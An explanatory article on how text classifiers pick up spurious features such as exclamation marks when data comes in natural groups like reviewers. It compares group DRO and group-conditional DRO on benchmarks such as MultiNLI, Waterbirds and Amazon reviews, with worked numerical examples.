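# Finding spurious features in text that comes in natural groups

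## Spurious features, natural groups and how robustness is measured

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text, such as spam or not spam, toxic or harmless, or a star rating. Developers train one on texts that already have labels, and training rewards the model for using anything in the text that helps predict those labels, even if it has little to do with the task. A *spurious feature* is a property of the text that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the link can fail on new data. Such a feature is fairly easy to find when researchers built the dataset around it, but much harder to find in text that comes in natural groups, such as reviews grouped by reviewer or conversation turns grouped by speaker.

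*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a suite of ten datasets for testing models on data unlike their training data, includes 539,502 Amazon reviews for the task of predicting star ratings from text. Each review has a rating from one to five stars and an identifier for its reviewer. If some of these reviewers use a lot of exclamation marks and also give generous ratings, counting exclamation marks would be a decent way to guess a rating, but it would fail badly on a new reviewer who writes "Broke after two days!!!"

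*Improving Aspect-Level Sentiment Analysis with Aspect Extraction* (2020) describes a model that classed an opinion of Windows 8 as positive although the text contained the word "hated". The paper's error analysis attributes the mistake to the model's focus on "!!!". It calls the focus on exclamation marks a prevalent trend in the two models it examines, and proposes more training examples with exclamation marks in both happy and angry contexts.

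Exclamation marks are part of *writing style*, which means how a text is written as opposed to what it says. Style includes punctuation, length, formality, dialect and function words (such as "the" and "of"). Punctuation differs enough between writers to be worth studying as a mark of style, and *Pull out all the stops* (2019) compares its use across authors, genres and periods. But style and content overlap. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey, notes that punctuation can also express sentiment, and cites a system that replaced "!!!" with a special label instead of deleting it. So "!!!" may carry information about both who is writing and how that person feels, which is one reason researchers disagree over what to count as spurious.

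### Correlation, reliance and harm

A correlation in the data, a model's reliance on that correlation, and the harm that follows when the correlation changes are easy to confuse, but each can occur without the next.

The correlation is a fact about the dataset, and it holds whether or not anyone ever trains a model. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, write the condition as

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y)$$

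which means that knowing the attribute $a$ (many exclamation marks, say) changes the probability of the label $y$ (five stars). The word "excellent" would meet this condition too. The formula therefore covers only the "predicts the label" half of the definition of a spurious feature, and someone still has to judge whether the feature determines the label.

The odds ratio is a common measure of the strength of such a link. For example, if 60 of 100 reviews with many exclamation marks have five stars, compared with 40 of 100 reviews with few, the odds of five stars are 60/40 (1.5) for the first set and 40/60 (about 0.67) for the second. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, or 2.25. A value of 1 would mean no association.

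*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), another survey, separates correlations that exist in the world from correlations that come from how a dataset was sampled. The link between exclamation marks and star ratings could be either kind. Cheerful people may really use more exclamation marks and give more stars. Or the link may come from the selection of reviewers, because Koh and colleagues kept only those with at least 150 reviews, and people who review that much may well punctuate and rate differently from everyone else. A more representative sample would weaken the link in the second case but not in the first.

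A *shortcut* is a spurious feature that a trained model relies on. A strong correlation between a feature and a label does not establish reliance. The clearest evidence comes from MultiNLI, a large set of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is associated with contradiction in this dataset, with an odds ratio of 2.86. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this figure alone does not show whether BERT, a widely used language model, uses the word after training on the data. To test such features, they had a language model rewrite examples to remove the feature while keeping the relation between the sentences the same, and then measured how far the classifier's probability for the associated label fell. One feature ("always" or "every" in the first sentence together with "never" or "no"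 in the second) had an odds ratio of 10.01, but the test did not show that either BERT or RoBERTa, a related model, relied on it. Reliance also depends on the model as well as the data, since three other features changed BERT's predictions but left RoBERTa's almost unchanged.

A shortcut does harm only when the correlation behind it no longer holds in the test data (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*). While the correlation holds, the shortcut may well raise accuracy. Some work even uses style on purpose. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that a reviewer's writing style is a useful signal of how that reviewer rates, and gives a model 20 other reviews by the same person alongside the review whose rating it must predict. On 1,334 reviewers absent from the training data, this model beat one without the extra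 reviews. The result is consistent with the idea that some links between style and rating carry over to new reviewers, but the 20 reviews also show what a person buys and complains about, so style may not explain all of the improvement.

### Two kinds of group

A *natural group* is a set of texts that belong together because of how the data arose, such as all the reviews by one person. An *attribute-by-label group* is one that researchers make by crossing a known spurious feature with the label.

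Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divided MultiNLI into six groups by crossing its three labels with the presence or absence of the negation words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". The smallest group, pairs where the second sentence follows from the first and a negation word occurs, has 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A model that treats "never" as a sign of contradiction will tend to fail on these pairs, so low accuracy on them is fairly direct evidence of the shortcut.

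One could do the same with reviews by crossing many or few exclamation marks with the five ratings, which gives ten groups. The one-star reviews with many exclamation marks would be the group to check for errors. But this requires already suspecting that exclamation marks are a spurious feature. Grouping by reviewer requires only the identifier that came with the data, but because no suspected feature defines the groups, they don't show which feature might be spurious.

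### Average loss and largest group loss

*Standard training* minimises the average error over all training examples. Its technical name is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable numbers inside the model, $\ell$ for the loss (a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse) and $(x_i, y_i)$ for the $i$-th of $n$ training texts with its label. Then

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

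Every review counts the same here regardless of who wrote it, so a prolific reviewer affects the result more than an occasional one.

*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. If $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of groups and group $g$ contains $n_g$ examples, the version that Sagawa and colleagues use comes to

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \,:\, g_i = g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

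This method computes the average loss within each group and trains the model to minimize the largest of these averages. It requires the group label of every training example, but no group labels at test time.

In an invented example, reviewer A wrote 800 reviews, on which the model's average loss is 0.2, and reviewer B wrote 200, on which it is 1.0. The overall average is 0.36. Suppose a change to the model would lower B's loss to 0.7 but raise A's to 0.3. The overall average would rise to 0.38, so the old model is better by the standard training objective. The largest group loss would fall from 1.0 to 0.7, so the new model is better by the group DRO objective. If the high loss on B came from a spurious feature, such as angry exclamation marks, group DRO would help without anyone having named the feature. If B just writes cryptic reviews, group DRO would make the model fit A's reviews less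 well in order to fit cryptic ones better.

### Measuring robustness

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. On the six MultiNLI groups, the BERT model that Sagawa and colleagues trained in the standard way reached 82.5 percent accuracy on average and 65.7 percent in the worst group. Group DRO at first raised worst-group accuracy only to 66.4 percent, because both models had fitted the training data almost perfectly and no group had much training loss left to reduce. When training ended early, group DRO reached 77.7 percent in the worst group, compared with 66.0 percent for standard training, but its average accuracy was about a point and a half lower.

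With six large groups, accuracy on the worst group is informative. In the Amazon test set, which has 1,334 reviewers with 75 reviews each, worst-group accuracy mostly reflects one very unusual reviewer. Koh and colleagues therefore use *10th-percentile accuracy*, the accuracy on the group that does worse than 90 percent of groups, which here is roughly the 133rd-worst reviewer. Their standard model got 71.9 percent on average and 53.8 percent at the 10th percentile, with accuracy on individual reviewers ranging from 12 to 100 percent.

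With only 75 reviews per reviewer, some variation in accuracy is due to chance. Koh and colleagues calculated that if the model were equally accurate on everyone, the 10th percentile would be 65.4 percent, so chance alone does not explain the gap between reviewers. A shortcut may not explain it either, because Koh and colleagues warn that some reviewers may write text that reveals little about their star ratings. For example, even a model that uses no shortcuts could not reliably predict a two-star rating from "Arrived on Tuesday".

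An *unseen-group test* is a test on groups, such as reviewers, that do not occur in the training data. It matters because a model may have picked up the habits of particular people, and those habits still work when the same people turn up in the test set. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness*, give the accuracy of standard training on both sorts of reviewer for three review datasets:

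| Dataset | Reviewers in the test | Average | 10th percentile | Worst reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | seen in training | 74.7 | 57.3 | 24.0 |
| Amazon | unseen | 71.9 | 53.3 | 12.0 |
| IMDB | seen in training | 65.4 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| IMDB | unseen | 63.2 | 42.9 | 15.0 |
| Yelp | seen in training | 64.0 | 55.9 | 26.9 |
| Yelp | unseen | 63.0 | 52.0 | 18.0 |

Accuracy is lower on unseen reviewers in every column. The averages fall by at most three points, while the 10th percentile falls by about four to five. The drop in the last column may partly reflect the number of reviewers, since the Amazon test has 626 seen reviewers and 1,334 unseen ones, and the minimum of a longer list tends to be lower. The three tests also differ in how they separate seen from unseen reviewers. Koh and colleagues assigned the Amazon reviewers at random, so the two groups are of the same general kind.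 For IMDB and Yelp, Liu and colleagues clustered reviewers using a language model's numerical representations of their reviews, then trained on one cluster and tested on another in order to produce a drop in accuracy.

### Why the feature is hard to locate

Liu and colleagues also observe that spurious features are hard to locate in natural groups. In a constructed benchmark such as Waterbirds, where researchers pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, researchers know what the spurious feature is and which images contain it. In reviews grouped by reviewer, a feature such as writing style can be "present in all the groups to varying degrees". Nearly all reviewers use an exclamation mark now and then, for example, so researchers can only compare heavier users with lighter ones, who also differ in what they buy and how easily they are pleased.

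That seems right, but Liu and colleagues argue it without testing it, and none of their experiments measures style. They also conjecture that giving groups different weights will reduce the effect of spurious features, so their training method ranks groups by accuracy and gives more weight to those that perform poorly. Their results on real reviews are accuracies per reviewer, which could improve for reasons unrelated to style. Their synthetic data provide little evidence either. Every group's inputs contain a shared random signal, and some groups' inputs also contain a signal specific to that group. One fixed rule computes the label from the combined input plus noise, so the group-specific signal helps determine the label and is not spurious by the definition used here.

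Anyone who has natural groups but no named spurious feature therefore has to search for one. The search starts with correlations, because finding them doesn't require a trained model. The next step is to check whether a trained model relies on the correlated features, and the last is to test on new groups whether that reliance does harm.

1. Examine the groups: how many reviews each person wrote, and how ratings and habits of writing vary from one person to the next.
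2. List candidate features, exclamation marks among them, and decide for each whether the task makes it spurious.
3. Compare groups. If exclamation marks go with five stars for one reviewer and with one star for another, the link is unstable and the feature deserves a closer look.
4. Test the model by editing the feature out of the text, leaving the correct rating unchanged, and checking whether the prediction moves.
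5. Train and select a model, using the feature if the search turned one up and only the groups if it did not, and check the result on reviewers whom the model has never met.

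## Why natural groups hide features that constructed benchmarks expose

Researchers who build a benchmark can skip most of that search, because they choose the spurious feature before they make the groups. Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, is the clearest case. Sagawa and colleagues put 95 percent of the waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, on oceans or lakes and the other 5 percent in forests, and did the reverse with landbirds. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, give the number of training images in each group:

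| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

Landbirds make up 98 percent of the birds on land backgrounds and 15 percent of those on water backgrounds. A rule that used only the background would be right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training images, or 95 percent. All 240 mistakes would fall in two of the four groups, where the rule would always be wrong. A table of accuracies by group would therefore make the rule's reliance on the background easy to see.

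Trained models can come close to following the background rule. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped standard training early, the model reached 93.8 percent accuracy on average but only 6.7 percent in the worst group. The shortcut is even easier to notice on the test images, where half of the birds of each kind appear on each background, so the background rule would score only 50 percent. Sagawa and colleagues could balance the test images this way because they made them themselves, and they note that they could not do so for their other datasets.

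### Text benchmarks with a named feature

People also named the feature before making the groups in the text benchmarks, although nobody pasted anything into the text. The choice of negation words for MultiNLI came from earlier work by Gururangan and colleagues, who found in 2018 that crowdsourcing had left a link between these words and contradiction. LaBonte and colleagues count contradictions in 76 percent of the training pairs with a negation word and 30 percent of those without one. In *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021) explain why the link is spurious with the sentences "Don't worry" and "Be calm", which mean much the same thing even though only the first contains a negation.

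CivilComments is a set of comments that a model must classify as toxic or not. The spurious feature is the mention of any of eight identities: male, female, LGBT, black, white, Christian, Muslim and other religion. About 16 percent of the 108,121 training comments that mention one of these are toxic, compared with 8 percent of the 160,917 that mention none.

Even with a list, people have to decide how to turn it into groups. LaBonte and colleagues treat the eight identities as a single yes-or-no feature, which gives four groups. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, keep the identities separate, which gives 16. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy is 80.4 percent in the first paper and 69.0 percent in the second. The figures come from different training runs, but finer groups would tend to lower worst-group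 accuracy anyway, because high accuracy on a large group can hide low accuracy on a small group within it. This problem is more severe when reviews are grouped by reviewer.

Research from 2026 still relies mainly on these datasets. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) and *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) report results on Waterbirds, MultiNLI, CivilComments and CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the spurious feature is gender. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) uses Waterbirds, MultiNLI and CelebA. *SAGE* (2026) and *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) test on images, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

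Some newer methods need less information than group DRO. The method in *Let Samples Sing in Chorus*, for instance, corrects a trained model without group labels. But the paper still measures success by worst-group accuracy on groups that people defined in advance, so the researchers know the feature even though the method does not use it. Most of the other correction methods use the groups directly. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compares several, and all but one require attribute-by-label groups. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), which extends group DRO, also uses them.

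### Clean and imperfect partitions

Zhou and colleagues call a division of the data a *clean partition* if all examples in each group share the same label and the same value of the spurious feature, as in the four Waterbirds groups. Reweighting clean groups can remove the link between background and bird. If each of the 56 waterbirds on land counts about 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land, those two groups have equal total weight. Weighting the other two groups to match makes all four combinations equally common, so the background no longer predicts the type of bird. Zhou and colleagues call this balanced distribution the ideal distribution.

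In an *imperfect partition*, groups mix several values of the spurious feature and several labels. Zhou and colleagues define the term slightly differently. In their definition, a group only has to mix several combinations of feature and label, but it must also be impossible to recover the ideal distribution by weighting whole groups. One person's reviews are almost always a mixture, since most people use exclamation marks in some reviews but not others, and give more than one rating.

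Zhou and colleagues prove that uneven frequencies alone cause no spurious features when the training data contain every possible input and each input has the same relation to its label as in the ideal distribution. But no collection of reviews contains every possible review, so a model can learn a feature that merely accompanies the useful ones in the training data.

### Why weighting whole reviewers can fail

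In practice, group DRO shifts weight towards groups with high loss as training goes on. Zhou and colleagues use an example with two groups to show that no such shift can remove the correlation in some imperfect partitions. Their example is abstract, but it translates easily into reviews. Suppose reviewers C and D each wrote 200 reviews, half of them with many exclamation marks and half with few:

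| | Few exclamation marks | Many exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer C | 50 negative, 50 positive | 0 negative, 100 positive |
| Reviewer D | 100 negative, 0 positive | 50 negative, 50 positive |

Taking both reviewers together, 150 of the 200 reviews with few exclamation marks are negative, compared with 50 of the 200 with many. Let $S=0$ stand for few exclamation marks, $S=1$ for many, and $Y=0$ for a negative review. If C gets weight $q$ and D gets weight $1-q$, then

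$$P(Y=0 \mid S=0) = q \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-q) \cdot 1 = 1 - \tfrac{q}{2}$$

$$P(Y=0 \mid S=1) = q \cdot 0 + (1-q) \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1-q}{2}$$

and the gap between them is

$$\left(1 - \tfrac{q}{2}\right) - \tfrac{1-q}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

for every value of $q$. With all the weight on C, the two probabilities are 1/2 and 0. With all of it on D, they are 1 and 1/2. Exclamation marks predict the label equally well in both cases.

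The useful reviews are in the same group as unhelpful ones. To weaken the link between many exclamation marks and a positive label, training would have to give more weight to D's 50 negative reviews with many exclamation marks. But giving D more weight also gives more weight to its 100 negative reviews with few exclamation marks, which strengthen the link between few exclamation marks and a negative label.

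Accuracy by reviewer does not reveal the shortcut either. Consider a model that predicts a positive label whenever a review has many exclamation marks and a negative label otherwise. It is right on 150 of C's 200 reviews and 150 of D's 200, so its accuracy is 75 percent for both, and group DRO would not give either reviewer's reviews more weight. Dividing the same 400 reviews by exclamation marks and label would reveal the shortcut, because the model would be right on every review in two groups and wrong on every review in the other two.

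Crossing each reviewer with the label requires no knowledge of the feature, but it wouldn't fix the problem here. Among negative reviews, the share with many exclamation marks is zero for C and one third for D, so no weighting can raise the overall share above one third. Among positive reviews, the share is two thirds for C and 100 percent for D, so no weighting can lower the overall share below two thirds.

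This outcome depends on C and D both having a gap of 1/2. When all reviewers use many exclamation marks equally often, the overall gap is the weighted average of the reviewers' gaps, so it stays at 1/2 for any weighting of C and D. Now add a reviewer E, whose 100 reviews with many exclamation marks are all negative and whose other 100 are evenly split. E's gap is -1/2, so giving E half of the total weight would bring the overall gap to zero. The exclamation-mark model would also be right on only 25 percent of E's reviews, so group DRO would shift weight toward E. Grouping by reviewer can therefore help with an unnamed feature if the feature predicts the opposite label for some reviewers and those reviewers' reviews are not too hard to classify for other reasons.

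### Experiments with imperfect partitions

Zhou and colleagues tested group DRO on CelebA, MultiNLI and a set of about 100,000 tweets. They trained with a clean and an imperfect partition of each dataset, but always measured worst-group accuracy on the clean groups of the test set. For the tweets, they merged the smallest of these groups into one. The figures below are percentages averaged over five runs with different random seeds. The group DRO figures come from the exponentiated-gradient version, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced.

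| Dataset | Standard training | Group DRO, clean partition | Group DRO, imperfect partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 86.1 | 42.9 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 77.9 | 69.7 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 56.0 | 35.2 |

With imperfect partitions, group DRO loses almost all of its advantage over standard training. A second version, which gives extra weight to the fixed fraction of groups with the highest losses, did only slightly better (46.0, 70.3 and 36.2 percent). But the three partitions are imperfect in different ways, and some support the two-group argument better than others.

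Zhou and colleagues divided MultiNLI into three groups using two sets of negation words, "nobody" and "nothing" in one and "no" and "never" in the other. The first group held all pairs without a negation word. The second combined contradictions containing "nobody" or "nothing" with non-contradictions containing "no" or "never", and the third swapped the two word sets. Giving the second group more weight weakens the link between "never" and contradiction but strengthens the link for "nobody". The paper's counts imply that under any weighting, contradictions will outnumber the other labels by more than three to one for at least one of the two word sets.

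The CelebA partition is a less convincing illustration. In the first group, all 65,487 men have dark hair, while half the women have dark hair and half are blond. In the second, half of the 2,774 men have dark hair and half are blond, while all 48,749 women have dark hair. By these counts, weighting each image in the second group about 4.7 times as heavily as each image in the first would make hair colour independent of gender. Only about one person in 12 would then be blond, whereas blond and dark hair are equally common in the ideal distribution. But since some weights do remove the correlation, a lack of such weights can't explain why group DRO fails on CelebA.

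The tweets are the closest to a natural case. Each has one of four labels (abusive, hateful, spam or normal), and dialect is the spurious feature. Sap and colleagues had found earlier that wording typical of minority dialects correlates strongly with toxicity labels. Zhou and colleagues used an existing classifier to sort the tweets into White-aligned, African American, Hispanic and other English, and made each dialect one group. About 60 percent of the tweets in the African American group are labeled abusive, compared with 18 percent in the White-aligned group. Weighting a whole dialect up or down changes neither percentage, so the link between dialect and label remains as long as more than one dialect has any weight.

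Grouping by dialect resembles grouping by writer because it puts people with similar language habits together. But unlike grouping by reviewer, it gives each group a single value of the spurious feature, so anyone who knows what the groups are can identify the feature.

Zhou and colleagues also grouped the tweets without using a named feature. They converted each tweet into a numerical representation of its meaning and used K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort the tweets into eight clusters. The exponentiated-gradient version of group DRO reached 32.8 percent in the worst group, slightly below standard training. This shows that group DRO can fail even when the partition wasn't designed to make it fail, although clusters of similar meaning aren't natural groups either.

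### When inexact groups still work

Group DRO can improve worst-group accuracy even when the partition is inexact. In a supplementary experiment on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related attribute, whether the person wears lipstick. They added four attributes that were not spurious, such as glasses and smiling, and crossed all five with hair colour to make 64 groups. Group DRO still reached 78.9 percent accuracy in the worst of the four original groups, compared with 86.7 percent when it used gender itself and 37.8 percent for standard training.

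This is probably because lipstick is a good stand-in for gender. Blond people without lipstick must include most of the blond men, so upweighting them gives more weight to the people on whom the shortcut fails. A reviewer's name helps in this way only if the reviews that contradict the shortcut are concentrated among certain reviewers. In the example of C and D, each reviewer has 50 such reviews out of 200.

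Missing group labels can be a bigger problem than inexact ones. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) tested group DRO with only some of the group labels. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 44 percent, compared with 60 percent for standard training and 83 percent for group DRO with all the labels. But on a set of coloured digits, group DRO with partial labels did better than standard training, raising worst-group accuracy from 13 to 36 percent.

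### Weighting examples inside each group

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is *group-conditional DRO*. It gives a weight to each group, as group DRO does, and a second weight to each example within its group. Training then works as follows:

1. The model trains on batches of examples, and groups with high loss gain weight after each batch.
2. At intervals, the algorithm sorts the examples in each group by their loss.
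3. The examples with the highest losses receive a large second weight, and the rest of the group receives a small one.
4. Training continues with the product of the two weights, adjusted for how common each group is.

The size of the favoured set depends on the size of the group. If the training data contain $N$ examples, of which $n_g$ belong to group $g$, and $\beta$ is a setting between 0 and 1, the fraction of the group that receives the large weight is roughly

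$$\frac{N - n_g}{N - \beta n_g}\,\beta$$

This fraction shrinks as the group grows. Zhou and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1 for the CelebA partition, which makes the fraction about 3 percent for the larger group and 7 percent for the smaller one. In the smaller group, each favoured image counts about 32 times as much as each of the others.

In the example of C and D, the reviews that contradict the shortcut are C's 50 positive reviews with few exclamation marks and D's 50 negative reviews with many. Tripling their weight would remove the correlation. A model that relied on exclamation marks would get exactly these 100 reviews wrong, so an algorithm that looks for high losses could find them even if no one had named the feature.

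Something similar seems to have happened on MultiNLI. Zhou and colleagues added up the weights during training and found that group-conditional DRO gave more weight to pairs that contain a negation word but are not contradictions. Group DRO mostly favoured the large group without negation words.

The results with imperfect partitions are much better than those of group DRO, but average accuracy falls:

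| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group-conditional DRO | Average, standard training | Average, group-conditional DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 40.1 | 82.9 | 95.9 | 89.3 |
| MultiNLI | 70.8 | 75.3 | 86.2 | 84.8 |
| Tweets | 34.3 | 48.4 | 79.7 | 72.0 |

On CelebA, the method recovers most of what group DRO achieved with clean groups. The results on the tweets are less encouraging, because worst-group accuracy rises by 14 points but average accuracy falls by almost eight, and the five runs vary a lot (the standard deviation in the worst group is 6.7 points). With the K-means clusters, worst-group accuracy was 45.1 percent and average accuracy 70.7 percent, and the runs varied by a similar amount. Whether the gain in worst-group accuracy justifies the loss in average accuracy depends on how much one cares about the groups with the lowest accuracy.

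A more serious limitation for natural groups is that the method still needs clean groups in the validation data, which researchers set aside for choosing between models. Zhou and colleagues chose their settings and models by accuracy on the worst-performing clean group in that data. A drop in that accuracy could also trigger new example weights, so the clean groups influenced training too. To use the method in the same way on reviews, someone would already have to know that exclamation marks were the problem. The experiments therefore show that group-conditional DRO can work without clean groups in the training data, but not that it can find a good model when the feature is unknown.

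High loss can also come from a wrong label, such as a star rating that the reviewer clicked by mistake, rather than from a shortcut or a cryptic text. When Jo and colleagues changed 30 percent of the Waterbirds training labels at random, the worst-group accuracy of group DRO, which uses loss as a guide, fell from 90.6 to 52.2 percent. They did not test group-conditional DRO, but it relies on high losses even more directly because it picks out individual examples.

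One method weights each training image by how closely it resembles validation images from the minority groups, such as waterbirds on land. With 30 percent of the labels wrong, it still reached 85.3 percent accuracy. But someone has to identify the background as the spurious feature and label the validation images accordingly, which people whose data comes in natural groups can't yet do.

### Later tests on natural groups

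Zhou and colleagues (2021) did not test any partition that grouped texts by author. Most tests with real reviewers concern other methods. Group DRO did not improve on standard training when Koh and colleagues used Amazon reviewers as groups, and the method in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) only matched standard training at the 10th percentile. These comparisons did not include group-conditional DRO, so its value for reviews grouped by reviewer is still unknown.

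The problem in the two-group example could explain why group DRO failed on Amazon reviews, but so could noisy estimates of each reviewer's loss or cryptic reviews. None of these tests measured whether the model relied on writing style or any other particular feature, so they can't show which of these explanations is right.

A natural group may also contain no usable shortcut. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) includes a dataset of animals and plants from Asia and Europe as a check on its own approach. Region is harder to infer from these images than whether they show an animal or a plant, so the dataset has groups but no practical spurious correlation. The paper's real-world case, household objects grouped by geographic region, also uses images rather than text.

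Once someone has named a feature, making clean groups can be easy. Ravuru and Srivastava express each feature they find as a rule that a program can check, then group examples by both their label and whether they have the feature, without any human annotation. For the Amazon reviews, the rule might be "at least three exclamation marks", which a computer could check in every review within seconds.

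## How a reviewer's identity becomes a shortcut to the rating

A rule such as "at least three exclamation marks" can predict star ratings even if no reviewer punctuates good and bad reviews differently. This happens when reviewers who use more exclamation marks also tend to give higher ratings. The exclamation marks then help identify who wrote the review, which in turn helps predict the rating.

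In a new example, two reviewers each write 100 reviews. Reviewer A is positive in 80 percent of them and uses exclamation marks in 60 percent. Reviewer B is positive in 30 percent and uses exclamation marks in 20 percent. Neither reviewer uses exclamation marks more often in positive reviews than in negative ones.

| | With exclamation marks | Without exclamation marks |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 48 positive, 12 negative | 32 positive, 8 negative |
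| Reviewer B | 6 positive, 14 negative | 24 positive, 56 negative |
| Both | 54 of 80 positive (67.5%) | 56 of 120 positive (46.7%) |

A's reviews are 80 percent positive with or without exclamation marks, and B's are 30 percent positive either way. The gap in the bottom row appears only because A wrote 75 percent of the reviews with exclamation marks and 33 percent of those without. If $S=1$ stands for a review with exclamation marks and $Y=1$ for a positive one, then

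$$P(Y=1 \mid S=1) = 0.75 \cdot 0.8 + 0.25 \cdot 0.3 = 0.675$$

Standard training rewards a model for using this gap. Always predicting "positive" would be right on 110 of the 200 reviews, while predicting "positive" only when there are exclamation marks would be right on 118. Combining exclamation marks with other habits, such as length, spelling and favourite words, could improve accuracy further. A model that recognised the author every time could label all of A's reviews positive and all of B's negative, and be right on 150 of the 200 without using anything either reviewer says about a product.

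### Between-group and within-group association

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For two yes-or-no properties, it is the share of texts that have both, minus the share we would expect if the two were unrelated. One can split the covariance of a feature $S$ and a label $Y$ into two parts for any grouping $G$, such as the reviewer:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y) = \mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y \mid G)] + \operatorname{Cov}(\mathbb{E}[S \mid G],\, \mathbb{E}[Y \mid G])$$

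Here $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The term $\mathbb{E}[\operatorname{Cov}(S,Y \mid G)]$ is the *within-group association*, the part of the feature-label correlation found among the texts of a single group, averaged over the groups. The other term is the *between-group association*, the part that comes from differences between the groups' averages.

For A and B, the within-group association is zero. A's rate of exclamation marks is 0.2 above the overall rate of 0.4, and A's rate of positive reviews is 0.25 above the overall rate of 0.55. B is below both rates by the same amounts, so the between-group association is

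$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.2)(0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-0.2)(-0.25) = 0.05$$

This equals the covariance in the pooled reviews, which is $0.27 - 0.4 \cdot 0.55$.

Reviewers C and D in the earlier example were the opposite case. Both used many exclamation marks in exactly half of their reviews, so the between-group association was zero and the whole link was within-group. Weighting the reviewers differently doesn't help much with A and B either. If A gets weight $q$ and B gets weight $1-q$, the covariance is $0.2\,q(1-q)$, which is zero only if one of them gets no weight.

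Adding a third reviewer can reverse the correlation, even if A and B write exactly as before. Suppose F uses exclamation marks in 90 of 100 reviews and is positive in only 10, again with no link between the two. Among the 300 reviews, 37.1 percent of those with exclamation marks are now positive, compared with 43.8 percent of those without. If F appears only after training, a model that learned the exclamation-mark rule from A and B will be right on 18 of F's 100 reviews.

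In practice, many people probably use more exclamation marks when they are pleased, but the increase varies from person to person. Suppose the overall rates for A and B stay the same, and A uses exclamation marks in 56 of 80 positive reviews and 4 of 20 negative ones, while B uses them in 9 of 30 positive reviews and 11 of 70 negative ones.

| | Covariance within the reviewer's texts | Positive, with exclamation marks | Positive, without |
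|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 0.08 | 93% | 60% |
| Reviewer B | 0.03 | 45% | 26% |
| Both | 0.055 (average) | 81% | 38% |

The between-group association is still 0.05, so the total is 0.105 and slightly more than half of it is within-group. The within-group part is more likely to hold for a new reviewer because it has the same direction for A and B. But its size varies, and a model that ignores the reviewer will still make mistakes. It would label a review with exclamation marks positive, which is correct for 81 percent of such reviews overall but only 45 percent of B's.

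A large within-group association doesn't make a feature legitimate, because the formula only shows where a correlation comes from.

### Known and new reviewers on Amazon

Amazon-WILDS, the dataset of Amazon reviews in WILDS, is a good place to look for this effect. Koh and colleagues put 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people into the training set. They test models on reviews by 1,334 new reviewers and on 75 further reviews from each of half the people in the training set. They assigned reviewers at random, so the new reviewers should be no harder to classify on average than the known ones.

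A reviewer's identity could affect a model's predictions in two ways. The model might recognise particular people by their habits, which would help on known reviewers but not on new ones. Or it might learn a general link between a style and generous ratings. Random assignment would make that link about equally common among known and new reviewers, so it would cause little difference in average accuracy between the two groups. The link would lead to errors on people like F, who go against the pattern, whether or not they were in the training data.

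In Liu and colleagues' baseline results, average accuracy is 2.8 points lower for new reviewers than for known ones, and accuracy at the 10th percentile is 4 points lower (three reviews out of 75). The drop in the average roughly measures how much the model benefits from training on other reviews by the same people. Some of that benefit could come from things other than style, such as the kinds of product a person buys.

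Most of the variation in accuracy between reviewers doesn't depend on whether the model was trained on their reviews. The 10th percentile is 17.4 points below the average for reviewers in the training data and 18.6 points below it for new ones. A general link between style and rating could cause some of this gap, but so could chance and reviewers whose text gives few clues to their rating.

Models show even less sign of recognising individual reviewers on Yelp. Koh and colleagues trained a model on about a million Yelp reviews by 11,856 people, again assigned at random. Its average accuracy was 71.5 percent for new reviewers and 70.9 percent for known ones, and the 10th percentile was 56.0 percent for both. Liu and colleagues' Yelp figures do show a drop, but they chose their split to produce one. Individuals may be harder to memorise in the Yelp training set because it has over nine times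 as many reviewers as the Amazon one and fewer than half as many reviews per person. This is only a guess, since the two experiments also use different language models.

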